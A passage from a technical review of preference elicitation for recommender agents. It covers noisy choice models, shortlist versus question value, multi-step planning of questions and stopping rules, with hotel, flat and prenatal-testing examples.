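These mistakes lower the EUS less than slips do because the serious ones are rare. At γ = 10, a guest choosing between A and D makes a mistake about 10% of the time, as often as in the slip example. But the EUS falls only from 0.674 to 0.662, compared with 0.641 with slips.

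The average loss from a pair is *z*/(1 + exp(γ*z*)). Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with γ = 3. A choice between options worth 1 and 0 loses 0.047 on average, because people seldom get it wrong. A choice between 1 and 0.99 loses 0.005, because getting it wrong hardly matters. A choice between 0.66 and 0.33 loses the most of the three, 0.089.

The largest possible loss for a pair is 0.279/γ, which occurs when the person is wrong about 22% of the time. For *k* options, it is

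*L*((*k* − 1)/e)/γ

where *L* is the Lambert function: *L*(*x*) is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by e to its own power. The loss can reach 0.463/γ with three options and about 1.1/γ with ten.

The same expression limits the conflict between recommending and learning, because Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the EUS of the best shortlist is at most this far below the EPU of the best question. The limit holds for any catalogue and any belief, and at γ = 10 it is only 0.028 for pairs. They also point out that someone comparing two options whose utilities differed by exactly the limit for pairs would pick the worse one 43% of the time. The limit is therefore small compared with the noise, but it may still be large compared with what the agent can gain by asking.

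### Five hotels and an unreliable guest

With the five hotels, the two aims diverge when γ is 1. A guest would then choose the wrong hotel 27% of the time even if one were perfect and the other worthless. The table gives four of the ten pairs. Its last column is the value of information, which is the EPU minus the 0.55 that B is worth without asking a question.

| Hotels shown | Chance of a mistake | EUS | EPU | Value of information |
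|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 44% | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.005 |
| A, D | 42% | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.010 |
| B, C | 41% | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.014 |
| C, D | 39% | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.020 |

The best shortlist is now A and B, but the best question is C and D. An agent that shows A and B gives up three quarters of the value of asking. The theoretical limit is too loose to reveal this loss, because it allows a gap of 0.279, more than twice the 0.134 that even perfect knowledge of the guest's tastes would be worth.

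C and D make a better question because they usually differ more in utility, so the guest's answer is more reliable. They make a worse shortlist because each is excellent on one feature and useless on the other, and she often picks the wrong one. The agent does best to recommend A if she picks C and B if she picks D, so the replacement step turns C and D into A and B. This could never do harm if the guest were truthful. But this guest finds A and B harder to tell apart, so she gets 0.555 by choosing between them herself and 0.570 if the agent asks about C and D and then recommends A or B based on her answer.

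Which pair to show depends on how much the final recommendation counts. Suppose the hotel she picks has a weight of 1 and the final recommendation has a weight of *W*, so the agent maximises EUS + *W* × EPU. Using unrounded values, we find that A and B are the best pair until *W* reaches about 1.9, A and D from there to about 4.4, and C and D beyond that. If she spends tonight in the hotel she picks and stays in the recommended one on later visits, the agent should show A and B for one later night, A and D for two to four, and C and D for five or more.

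The two aims do conflict here, but the choice of question matters little. Even the best question improves the final recommendation by only 0.020, compared with 0.124 with a truthful guest, so it would not be worth asking if answering were even a small burden. At γ = 10, A and D are again the best shortlist, and no other pair is a better question.

### Choosing as if answers were truthful

An agent rarely knows γ exactly. Astudillo and colleagues have the agent choose the shortlist as if the person made no mistakes, but allow for mistakes when it updates its belief. They prove that the resulting question value is within *L*((*k* − 1)/e)/γ of the best any question could achieve with a truthful person. With the unreliable hotel guest, this method selects A and D, a pair that scores about 0.01 below the best pair on each measure.

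Viappiani and Boutilier tested the same shortcut on simulated users and found no advantage in optimising for the noise directly. With shortlists of three rental listings, greedy selection found the best flat in about five rounds at γ = 20 and about 12 at γ = 5. The shortcut was less dependable on the housing records. With pairs of homes and γ = 5, greedy selection sometimes got stuck on a home that wasn't the best, while query iteration from a carefully chosen starting list did well. If recommendations stop improving while answers still contradict one another, a designer could try switching methods.

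Updating with the wrong noise model is more dangerous. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) object that most step-by-step methods treat every answer as a strict rule, so people cannot revise an opinion. Their method adds a normally distributed error to the difference in utility.

### How people actually make mistakes

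The logistic model assumes that choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. In experiments, they also depend on the kind of trade-off. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give the example of a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. It is easy to see that most people should prefer a plan at $11 and $3.45. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to judge, because which plan is better depends on how much data the person uses.

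Shubatt and Yang model the ease of a comparison as how much two options differ in value, divided by how dissimilar they are. When people faced the same choices more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between products with several features.

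This could remove much of the advantage of asking about C and D. For a guest who gives comfort a weight of 0.7, D beats C by 0.475 in utility and B beats A by 0.241, so the logistic model predicts that she will find the first comparison much easier. But C and D are far more dissimilar than A and B. If dissimilarity is the sum of each hotel's advantages over the other, weighted by their importance to her, the ratio of utility difference to dissimilarity is 0.51 for C and D and 0.46 for A and B, so she would find the two comparisons about equally hard.

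A designer can look for such effects by repeating a few questions later in the conversation. If a person makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, her two answers to a repeated question will differ 18% of the time. If they differ much more often on pairs with steep trade-offs, the agent should probably trust those answers less.

Adding a third option can also bias a choice between two others. Suppose the agent shows the student flats 1, 2 and 4. Flat 2 is plainly worse than flat 1 but hard to compare with flat 4, so its presence makes flat 1 look better. Economists call this a decoy effect, and Shubatt and Yang's model predicts it. The logistic model doesn't, because it assumes that an extra option never changes the relative chances of picking the other two. An agent that uses the logistic model would take the extra picks of flat 1 as evidence that the student doesn't mind travelling. So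 when the replacement step leaves a place empty, the agent should not fill it with an arbitrary flat, even though this would be harmless if choices were truthful.

Some errors are the same every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal them. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function explains both choices if people take the probabilities at face value. The usual explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If so, their answers to gamble questions reflect both what they want and how they perceive risk.

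In *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, Hines and Larson (2010) simulated a person who distorts probabilities this way. The program asked about gambles until it could supposedly guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true loss exceeded the guarantee in about 30% of runs, and exceeded it by more than 0.15 in 4%. Hines and Larson chose a decision with probabilities near 0 and 1, where the distortion is greatest, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary decisions.

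Their remedy starts by finding a probability *p* that carries half as much weight for the person as 1 − *p*. Later questions use only these two probabilities, so the program can remove the distortion from the answers. But finding *p* took about 14 questions on average, and the heart-transplant participants who gave up did so before answering that many. If the final decision involves no risk, it is simpler to ask questions that don't involve gambles.

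### Showing one option at a time

A voice assistant or a small screen may present only one option. If the person has to take it and says nothing afterwards, the agent learns nothing. If she gives feedback, the agent must choose between pleasing her now and learning for later, even if her feedback is perfectly reliable.

Suppose the agent books one hotel for a guest tonight, and tomorrow she truthfully reports whether it was worth at least 0.5 to her. B has the highest expected utility tonight, 0.55, and after her report the next booking has an expected utility of 0.669. The two values are 0.515 and 0.673 for A, and 0.50 and 0.674 for D. If the agent learns nothing more after that report, it should book B for a guest with up to nine later nights, A for one with 10 to 21, and D for one with more. This is the same conflict between simple and cumulative regret, on a small scale.

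The conflict can disappear if the guest is free to decline. Suppose she sees the hotel's details before committing and already has a room elsewhere that is worth 0.5 to her. That room then acts as the second option on a shortlist. Offering D gives her 0.625 on average, because she takes it only when it suits her, while offering B gives her 0.614. D is also the better question, so it now serves both aims. The aims can still conflict when one option on a shortlist is fixed, but a real opportunity to decline helps both the guest and the agent.

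The agent also has to interpret a refusal correctly. The film recommender by Ryu and colleagues treats "none of these" as an invisible extra film that the user can pick. It removes this option when it asks which of two films the user prefers, because the user may not want to watch even the preferred one. An agent that treated a stated preference as a decision to watch would overestimate how much people like the films it shows them.

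### Asking about features instead

A feature question may be easier to answer than a comparison between two complete options, which can make it the better question despite the theorem. Suppose the agent asks a guest, "Do you care more about comfort or location?" If she answers truthfully, the question's value is 0.674, the same to three decimals as for comparing hotels A and D, so the better question is the one she answers more reliably. If she gets the feature question wrong 5% of the time, its value is 0.657, while the hotel comparison is worth 0.641 if she gets it wrong 10% of the time. If she gets the feature question wrong 30% of the time, its value falls to 0.584.

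Ryu and colleagues' agent can make this kind of comparison because it models errors separately for questions about films and questions about attributes. Each attribute can also have its own error rate, which makes sense because people may agree more on what "violent" means than on what "cheesy" means.

Reliability is hard to judge in advance, because people can be confident about what matters to them and still choose differently. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Specific requests were more useful. People who had requested brevity, including in past conversations, rewarded length less, and people who had requested longer answers rewarded it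 more. An agent that asks about features should therefore ask about concrete ones, for example "Do you want something shorter than this?"

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the prompts they had written to describe those preferences. The advantage of choices over prompts was largest among people whose decisions showed more inconsistencies like those in the $3,000 example. Participants often picked the less accurate method, so letting users decide how to express their preferences isn't a safe solution.

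These results don't rule out feature questions, because a well-chosen question has to settle only one point, while a written prompt is meant to describe everything at once. The agent can check whether feature questions or shortlists work better by asking a few of each and testing how well the answers predict the person's next choices.

### Lists that tire people

A longer list is never worse for a truthful guest with unlimited patience, but it can be worse for a guest who makes mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users whose mistakes followed a logistic model when choosing from the 187 rental listings. The value of the greedy shortlist peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined. Although these users tended to pick the better of two flats, they did worse with a randomly selected pair than with the agent's best single recommendation.

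The simulation kept γ fixed, so it didn't include people getting tired. If they skim longer lists and make more mistakes, the best length will be shorter. The best third hotel adds only 0.006 to the EUS for a truthful guest, so if the effort of reading about it outweighs that gain, two hotels are enough.

The agent can detect skimming by shuffling the options. If people keep picking whatever comes first, their picks partly reflect position. The agent should then shorten the list or use a model of choice that accounts for people reading from the top and stopping early.

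Splitting a long task into shorter ones also helps. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, Grillo and Zappalà (2026) ask a person to rank a few options at a time and put blank cards between them, with more cards for a bigger difference in quality. Each session starts from the probabilities the program updated after the previous one. The program gives every possible answer some probability, so it can still use answers that conflict between sessions. In simulations covering 768 combinations of settings, accuracy rose with the number of sessions, and the cards added useful information beyond the ranking. Short sessions suit someone who will return, such as a health official comparing regions, better than someone choosing a film for tonight.

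### Preferences that form during the conversation

The theorem compares a person's choices from different shortlists using the same utility function. If seeing a shortlist changes what she wants, the EUS and EPU of two shortlists may refer to different utility functions, and then comparing them no longer makes sense. Such a change differs from noise, which makes her answers vary around a stable preference.

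In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions without help. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. For every feature except gender, some participants needed help and others didn't, so a designer can't prepare a fixed list of features that need explaining.

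The study was small, and Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success without testing whether it lasted or predicted a purchase. But the study shows that the right response to "I don't know" may be an example instead of another question.

Saracay and colleagues built this into a simulated shopper who starts with preferences about roughly four of the 37 relevant features of a fashion item. The shopper forms other preferences only when the agent mentions those features in a suitable way, then picks one of five recommended products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received every preference in advance. After five turns of conversation, the shopper picked the right product only 27.6% of the time. Part of the drop came from shoppers who were shown the right product but hadn't learned enough to recognise it. In such cases, the real EUS of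 a shortlist is lower than the agent calculates, because the calculation assumes the person can judge every feature that matters to her.

Researchers disagree about how much of what people say they want is made up on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgements used to train AI systems, cites decades of experiments in which wording changes people's choices. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. People may also choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Shubatt and Yang explain these reversals differently. They argue that the preference is stable, but some gambles are harder than others to compare with an amount of money. When they asked people to value gambles in probabilities instead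 of dollars, the overall pattern of reversals disappeared. This suggests that some apparent changes of mind are mistakes caused by hard comparisons, although it doesn't explain how a shopper could have a preference about a feature she has never heard of.

An agent can roughly tell the cases apart by asking again. If the student's answers keep varying in both directions, the agent can treat them as noise around a weak preference. If they change once, after she sees her first unfurnished flat, and then stay the same, she has probably formed a new preference. The agent should then give little weight to her earlier answers about furniture. If her answers change with the wording of the question, the agent should describe the options as she will experience them.

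When people are new to a subject, the agent can begin with varied examples and short explanations, and rely on the best shortlist only once their answers are stable. The early examples may be poor recommendations, so the agent should explain that they are meant to show what is available.

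## Planning more than one question ahead

Most of the methods so far choose each question as if it were the last. This can fail even when people answer perfectly, because two questions may be worth a lot together and nothing separately.

Suppose an agent is booking rooms for two friends. It doesn't know if the first friend likes to sleep with the window open (*a*), or if the second does (*b*). Each is equally likely to like it or not, independently of the other. A shared room (option X) is worth 1 to them if their preferences match and 0 if they differ. Separate rooms (option Y) are worth 1 if their preferences differ and 0 if they match, because friends with the same habits would rather share.

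Without asking anything, the agent gets an expected utility of 0.5 from either booking. If it asks only the first friend and she says yes, the second is still equally likely to say yes or no, so X and Y are still worth 0.5 each. The same is true if she says no. Asking only the second friend doesn't help either. But if the agent asks both, it always books the right rooms, so its expected utility rises to 1.

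An agent that uses one-step value of information therefore books without asking. One that maximises information gain about *a* and *b* would ask, because each answer provides 1 bit. But the first answer provides no information about which booking is better, so an agent that measured information about the best option would also have no reason to ask.

Once the agent has one answer, the other is worth 0.5 by itself, so the value of asking grows as the agent learns. In contrast, each option added to a shortlist adds less than the one before. Wrong answers reduce the value of a plan more when it needs several answers. If each friend answers wrongly 10% of the time, the agent judges correctly whether they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the two questions together are worth 0.32 instead of 0.5.

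The agent could instead offer the friends a choice between X and Y. If they know each other's habits, one answer is enough to decide. Offering real options avoids the trap in general. Suppose the agent's current best option is *x*, and the person might prefer *y*. If she compares them truthfully, she gets *y* when it is better and *x* otherwise, so the comparison has positive value. One-step choice can therefore get stuck with only zero-value questions only if the agent can't offer such a comparison or the answers are unreliable. Even a positive value may be too small to justify the burden of answering.

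### The interview as a single decision problem

In Boutilier's POMDP (short for "partially observable Markov decision process"), the agent acts without seeing the true state of the world. The model has four parts:

- The state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout.
- The actions are all the questions and all the recommendations. A recommendation ends the interview.
- Each question has a cost, and the final recommendation earns its utility to the person.
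- After each answer, the agent updates its belief by Bayes's rule, allowing for mistakes.

Let *V*(*B*) be the highest expected total the agent can achieve from belief *B*. Then *V*(*B*) is the larger of two numbers:

recommend now: highest expected utility under *B*

ask the best question: max over *q* of [−cost(*q*) + Σ *P*(*r*) × *V*(*B* after *r*)]

Boutilier also discounts later results slightly. One-step choice uses the same comparison but replaces *V* in the second line with the expected utility of recommending immediately after the answer.

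The agent can solve the friends' problem by working backwards. Suppose each question reduces its payoff by 0.1. With both answers, the agent can get a payoff of 1. With one answer, it can get 0.5 by booking immediately or 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by asking the other friend, so it should ask. At the start, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 from booking. The one-step method assumes the agent will book after one answer, which makes asking worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so an agent using it books without asking.

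Boutilier's example has six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, but the agent doesn't know which two. The other four are worth about 0.05 each. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe decision guarantees a seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

At first, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35. If the agent learns that she likes outcome 1, the expected utility of the best risky decision rises to 0.725, still below the safe choice's 0.75. No single question about an outcome can change the recommendation, so the one-step method makes the safe choice without asking. But two or three truthful answers would identify both outcomes she likes and lead to a decision worth 0.95. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, asking for those answers would reduce that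 utility by about 0.05 on average.

The trap exists because Boutilier's agent asks only about single outcomes. If it could ask whether the user would rather have the safe decision or a particular risky one, the question would be worth more than it costs. The risky decision has a one-in-six chance of being right for her, in which case she would gain 0.2, so the question would be worth about 0.033.

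### Why an exact plan is out of reach

An exact solution gives the best action for every possible belief. Standard POMDP methods rely on a finite set of states, but utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many utility functions and even more beliefs about them. There are also infinitely many questions, because gamble questions can use any probability.

Looking a few steps ahead from the current belief is easier, but the computation grows quickly. With the 17,391 pairs of rental listings and two possible answers to each comparison, the agent must consider about 35,000 sequences of questions and answers to look one question ahead, 1.2 billion for two and 42 trillion for three.

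Boutilier therefore used an approximation. The program represents a belief as a weighted mixture of blocks, each covering a range of values for every utility. Before any interviews, it trains a formula to estimate the value of each question. On a problem with four outcomes, training took more than three hours on a computer of the time, and the estimates deviated from the equation for *V* by about 2.5% on average. Choosing a question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second.

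In the example with the circle, the program asked a sequence of questions where the one-step method asked none. But it sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to recommend the best decision. In other tests, it often looped or asked nonsensical questions. Boutilier attributes this to the rough estimates.

Another likely cause is that, when its belief is a mixture, the program averages a question's value over the blocks, as if the agent were about to learn at no cost which block was right. The right booking is worth 1 for each of the four possible pairs of friends, so the average would value any question at 1 minus its cost, even "Do you like coffee?", and the agent would ask that question instead of booking. Boutilier's proof that this averaging is exact assumes that *V* for a mixture equals the average of *V* for its parts. *V* for the mixture is usually lower,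 because the agent has to choose one action for the whole mixture.

### A ceiling on what planning can achieve

Before planning, an agent can work out how much a perfect plan could gain. Suppose it asks *T* questions with *k* possible answers each, and the person answers truthfully. There are at most *k*ᵀ sequences of answers, even if each question depends on the earlier answers, and each sequence leads to one recommendation. Now put all these recommendations on a single list. If the person chose from the list herself, she would do at least as well as with the one the plan gives her. Before subtracting the cost of asking,

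value of any plan ≤ highest EUS of any shortlist of *k*ᵀ options

This extends the reasoning behind the one-step theorem to a whole interview.

If the agent is allowed to ask any question, it can reach the ceiling. It takes the best list of *k*ᵀ options, gives each a *T*-digit number using *k* different digits, and asks for one digit of the favourite's number at a time. With eight flats numbered 000 to 111 in binary, three questions of the form "Is your favourite one of these four?" identify it. The agent can fix all three questions in advance. But the student has to read about all eight flats before she can answer the first question, so the plan reduces how much she clicks but not how much she reads.

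For the five hotels, the best single comparison has a value of 0.674, and the best list of four has an EUS of 0.684. A second yes-or-no question can therefore add at most 0.010, however well the agent plans. With more questions, the upper limit soon becomes the value of knowing everything about the person, because ten yes-or-no questions correspond to a list of 1,024 options, which is more than many catalogues contain.

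### Showing one shortlist after another

Viappiani and Boutilier's proof that the best shortlist is also the best question covers only a single step. It does not show how much an agent loses by repeatedly showing the best one-step shortlist.

With two comparisons, the one-step agent first shows hotels A and D. If the guest picks A, it compares A with C, and if she picks D, it compares B with D. Its final recommendation is worth 0.6833 on average. A better plan starts with A and B, then compares A with C or B with D, depending on her choice. Its final recommendation is worth 0.6843 on average, the highest value possible.

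The difference comes from guests whose weight on comfort is between 0.466 and 0.511. They prefer A to D but like B best. After such a guest picks A over D, the one-step agent uses its last question to compare A and C, so it never discovers that she likes B best.

This gain of 0.001 depends on the guest answering the second question. If she leaves after the first screen and keeps her pick, A and B give her only 0.662, compared with 0.674 for A and D. Starting with A and B is therefore better only if the chance that she leaves then is below about 8%. So the two aims can conflict again when a second question follows, even if the guest never makes a mistake, though the difference is very small with these hotels.

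In other cases, the kind of question the agent can ask may limit it more than its failure to plan. Suppose the user would enjoy exactly one of eight films. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it if each can ask about any group of films. But three comparisons between pairs of films can find the best of only four, so the agent has a 50% chance of recommending the right one. Better planning can't close this gap, because each question covers only two films.

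### Planning for the worst answers

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) studies high-stakes decisions, such as how a Los Angeles agency should allocate scarce housing to homeless people. The agent has a set of possible utility functions but no probabilities, so it plans for the worst case. It picks the first question to maximise the utility it can guarantee from its final recommendation, assuming that the answer will be the least helpful one possible. It picks each later question in the same way, up to question *K*. It then calculates each option's lowest utility across the functions that still fit the answers, and recommends the option for which this is highest. The answers may contradict the person's true preferences slightly, as long as the errors add up to no more than a fixed total.

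This nested problem is too hard to solve directly, so Vayanos and colleagues simplify it in two ways. They either choose all *K* questions together in advance, or choose them one at a time, using the answers so far but treating each question as if it were the last. The table shows the guaranteed utility in simulations, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee without questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge.

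| Questions | Planned together, fixed in advance | Chosen one at a time, adapted to answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the first covers every possible set of answers and the second shows the lowest guarantee among 50 simulated people. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that reacting to answers matters more than planning a fixed questionnaire. Planning ten fixed questions also took more than two hours, while the adaptive version took less than a second per question.

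The adaptive version also gave far better guarantees than five other methods, the best of which asked questions at random and reached 0.54 after ten questions. This supports choosing questions for their effect on the recommendation, but it isn't evidence for or against looking ahead, because the adaptive version didn't look ahead. Its advantage was also mainly in the worst case. After ten questions, its recommendation ranked 4.3 on average in the person's true order of preference, while one of the other methods did slightly better, at 4.0.

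Looking further ahead doesn't help if the agent's goal gives it no reason to ask. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if an agent can recommend any blend of its options and maximises only worst-case utility, no set of questions can raise the utility it can guarantee. Suppose a hotel is available for every comfort rating *x* between 0 and 1, with a location rating of 1 − *x*. The hotel with 0.5 on both is worth 0.5 to every guest. A guest who cares equally about comfort and location gets 0.5 from any hotel, so asking questions can't raise the guarantee. But if all weights on the two features are equally likely, asking which feature matters more would raise average utility from 0.5 to 0.75. It would also cut the maximum regret from 0.5 to zero, so an agent that minimises maximum regret would ask.

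### Searching a tree of questions

In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, to plan several questions ahead. The program starts from the answers so far and simulates many continuations of the interview. In each one, it tries a next question, draws an answer according to its current belief, and continues with further questions and answers. It then scores the first question by how much uncertainty the whole continuation removed. It runs more simulations for questions that score well, and when time runs out, it asks the one with the highest average score.

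The search skips most of the tree but must update the belief at every simulated step. Wang and colleagues use an approximate update that takes less than a second.

The experiments compared tree search with random questions and five other rules, some designed to be less short-sighted, on problems with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 criteria. After two, four, six and eight comparisons, tree search left the least uncertainty about the person's utility function, pairs of options and the ranking. In most settings, its lead grew with the number of questions.

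These tests measured only uncertainty, the same quantity the search tries to reduce. In the flat-hunting example, such a program would plan questions about the student's furniture, even though the answers couldn't change the recommendation. A designer could keep the search but score each continuation by the expected utility of its final recommendation, minus a penalty for the questions asked. That version would ask both friends about the window.

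### How much looking ahead gains in practice

Few studies directly compare planning one question ahead with planning several ahead, and the available comparison measures information. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained language models on Twenty Questions, a game in which a player must identify a hidden item. They rewarded the models for the information expected either from the next question alone or from several questions in a row. They found that planning several questions ahead can help when a question that reveals little by itself makes later ones more informative.

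*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) discusses the same issue for an assistant that has no history with its user. The assistant asks about 5 of 15 features of a response, such as its level of detail or use of humour. It then predicts the user's preferences on all 15, using what it has learned from other users about which preferences go together. For example, someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too.

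They compared four adaptive one-step rules with random questions on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. A language model rated how well the final responses suited simulated users, on a scale from 1 to 5. On each set, the adaptive rules differed by at most 0.04 points, and random questions scored 0.01 below the best of them. Random questions beat two of the adaptive rules on the mathematics problems, though differences this small could be due to chance.

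Bose and colleagues argue that planning would add little here, because the assistant can already infer many other preferences from each answer. But they didn't test a planner. Similar scores for several one-step rules don't prove that a good plan would score the same, and there was room to improve. Five adaptive questions closed only 24% of the gap between assuming that everyone has average preferences and knowing each user's preferences fully, while five random questions closed 21%. The adaptive rules saved about one question per user.

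Bose and colleagues' results show that optimising a whole conversation can work less well than choosing one question at a time. A language model that learned its questions by trial and error, with a reward only for the final response, achieved 55% to 76% of the possible improvement over a generic response, while the one-step method achieved 77% to 87%. On the mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions. With 15 features, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of the five helped. They attribute the model's weakness to this sparse feedback, so the comparison isn't a fair test of planning with a good model of preferences.

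### When to plan

Bose and colleagues expect planning to matter more when the agent can ask about only a small fraction of the features, when a few features matter far more than the rest, or when the agent knows less about which preferences tend to go together. When the agent can ask only a few questions, it is harder to make up for a poor first one. But with a single question left, there is nothing to plan, and with many left, a one-step agent can usually recover from a poor first question.

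Planning also helps when preferences interact, so that one answer is useful only in combination with another. This happens most easily with questions about features. If the agent can instead ask people to choose between real options, and people can judge those options reliably, it should usually try that before building a planner.

Where feature questions are necessary, looking two steps ahead often takes little computation. With 15 yes-or-no features, there are only 840 combinations of two different questions and their answers, compared with 1.2 billion for questions about pairs of rental listings. But two steps may not be enough. If the agent were booking for three friends who would share only if all three preferences matched, and a wrong booking were bad enough, it might have to look three questions ahead to find any reason to ask the first.

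## Deciding when to stop asking

An agent can stop asking for any of four reasons:

- **The next question isn't worth its cost.** If *c* is the trouble of answering, in units of utility, the agent stops when no question has a value of information above *c*.
- **The expected loss is small.** The agent stops when Σ *P*(*u*) × [highest utility under *u* − *u*(recommended option)] is below a tolerance.
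- **The maximum regret is small.** The agent stops when the largest loss under any utility function that still fits the answers is below a tolerance.
- **The person has had enough.** She stops when the best option she has seen is at least as good as what she expects from another round, minus the trouble of going on.

### Question cost and expected loss

Suppose the student choosing a flat has said that she prefers flat 1 to flat 4, and one answer in ten is wrong. The probability that travel costs her 25 francs a minute falls from 30% to 4.5%, and the expected loss from recommending flat 1 falls to 5.7 francs a month. Suppose the agent could then ask a second comparison that separates the two travel costs equally well. If her answer contradicted the first, the two would cancel out and the probability would return to 30%, where flat 1 is still the best recommendation. Neither answer would change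 the recommendation, so the second question has no value. An agent that weighs the value of each question against the burden of asking it would therefore stop, while one that asks until the expected loss is within a tolerance of 5 francs a month would continue.

If she had said "flat 4", the expected loss would be 24 francs and the second question would be worth 11 francs. There would be a 26% chance that her second answer would contradict her first. The agent would then switch to flat 1, which would be better by 43 francs a month on average. The question would be worth asking unless answering it bothered her more than an extra 11 francs on the rent.

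The two measures together are enough to decide many cases. A question's value is the expected fall in the loss, so no series of questions can be worth more than the current expected loss. The agent should stop if a single question costs more than that, and it should ask a question that is worth more than it costs. Otherwise, it has to look more than one question ahead. After "flat 1", for example, it could ask a second question, and a third only if she contradicts herself. This plan is worth 3.5 francs and takes 1.14 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if a question costs less than about 3 francs. An agent that looks only one question ahead would never start it, because it takes two contradictions to change the recommendation to flat 4.

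To decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent also has to measure the person's effort on the same scale as the question's value, and that effort varies between questions. Chajewska and colleagues point out that a gamble is harder to judge near the person's point of indifference, and that a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than one about an outcome discussed earlier. The agent can require harder questions to have more value before it asks them.

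The agent can stop once the expected loss falls below a set tolerance. This rule doesn't require an estimate of how burdensome each question is, but it also doesn't account for whether asking can still help. If the student's choice depends on whether she will get on with her neighbours, and she can't know that yet, the expected loss may stay above the tolerance however many questions she answers. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the number of questions.

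### Advising on prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues used a tolerance for expected loss in their system for advising pregnant women. A woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is more likely to cause one than amniocentesis, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier. Doctors had tended to recommend testing to every woman over 35. The researchers found that the best strategy depends heavily on how a woman feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

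The system's initial belief came from an earlier study that had recorded the utilities of 51 pregnant women on a scale from 0 to 1. For each outcome, the program fitted a normal distribution to these utilities. It treated the utilities of different outcomes as independent because 51 women were too few to estimate reliably how those utilities were related.

Each question has the woman choose between an outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *s*. If she prefers the outcome, its utility is above *s*. Otherwise, it is below *s*. The program has to choose both the outcome and *s*, which is called the split point.

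Suppose a patient can either live with a condition or have an operation that cures 70% of patients and kills the rest. If a cure is worth 1 and death 0, the operation has an expected value of 0.7. The agent treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for living with the condition. The average is 0.5, so the agent would recommend the operation if it asked the patient nothing.

| Split point | Information gain about the utility (bits) | Expected utility after the answer | Value of information |
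|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.725 | 0.025 |

Asking whether the utility is above or below 0.5 removes the most uncertainty, but a patient who answers "above" may still be better off with the operation, because the utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The two choices are equally good at 0.7, so either answer to a question about 0.7 identifies the better one.

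Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when utilities are independent, the best split point is a value at which two strategies tie. If *n* strategies could be best for some value of the utility, the program has at most 2*n* − 1 points to check. It checks these points for every outcome and asks the question with the highest value of information.

After each answer, the program updates its belief, draws a random sample of utility functions from it, and uses the sample to estimate the expected loss. It stops asking when the estimated loss falls below a threshold.

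To test the system, the researchers split the 51 women into five groups. The system learned from four groups and made recommendations for the fifth, and the researchers repeated this with each group held out, for every age in the model. The ranges in the table are across ages.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
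| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The tighter threshold more than doubled the number of questions and cut the largest loss by more than two thirds. A full interview about the 70 or more outcomes would still need far more than nine gambles. The questions were also fairly easy, because the split point was on average 0.21 from the woman's true utility, and 0.41 from it in the first question.

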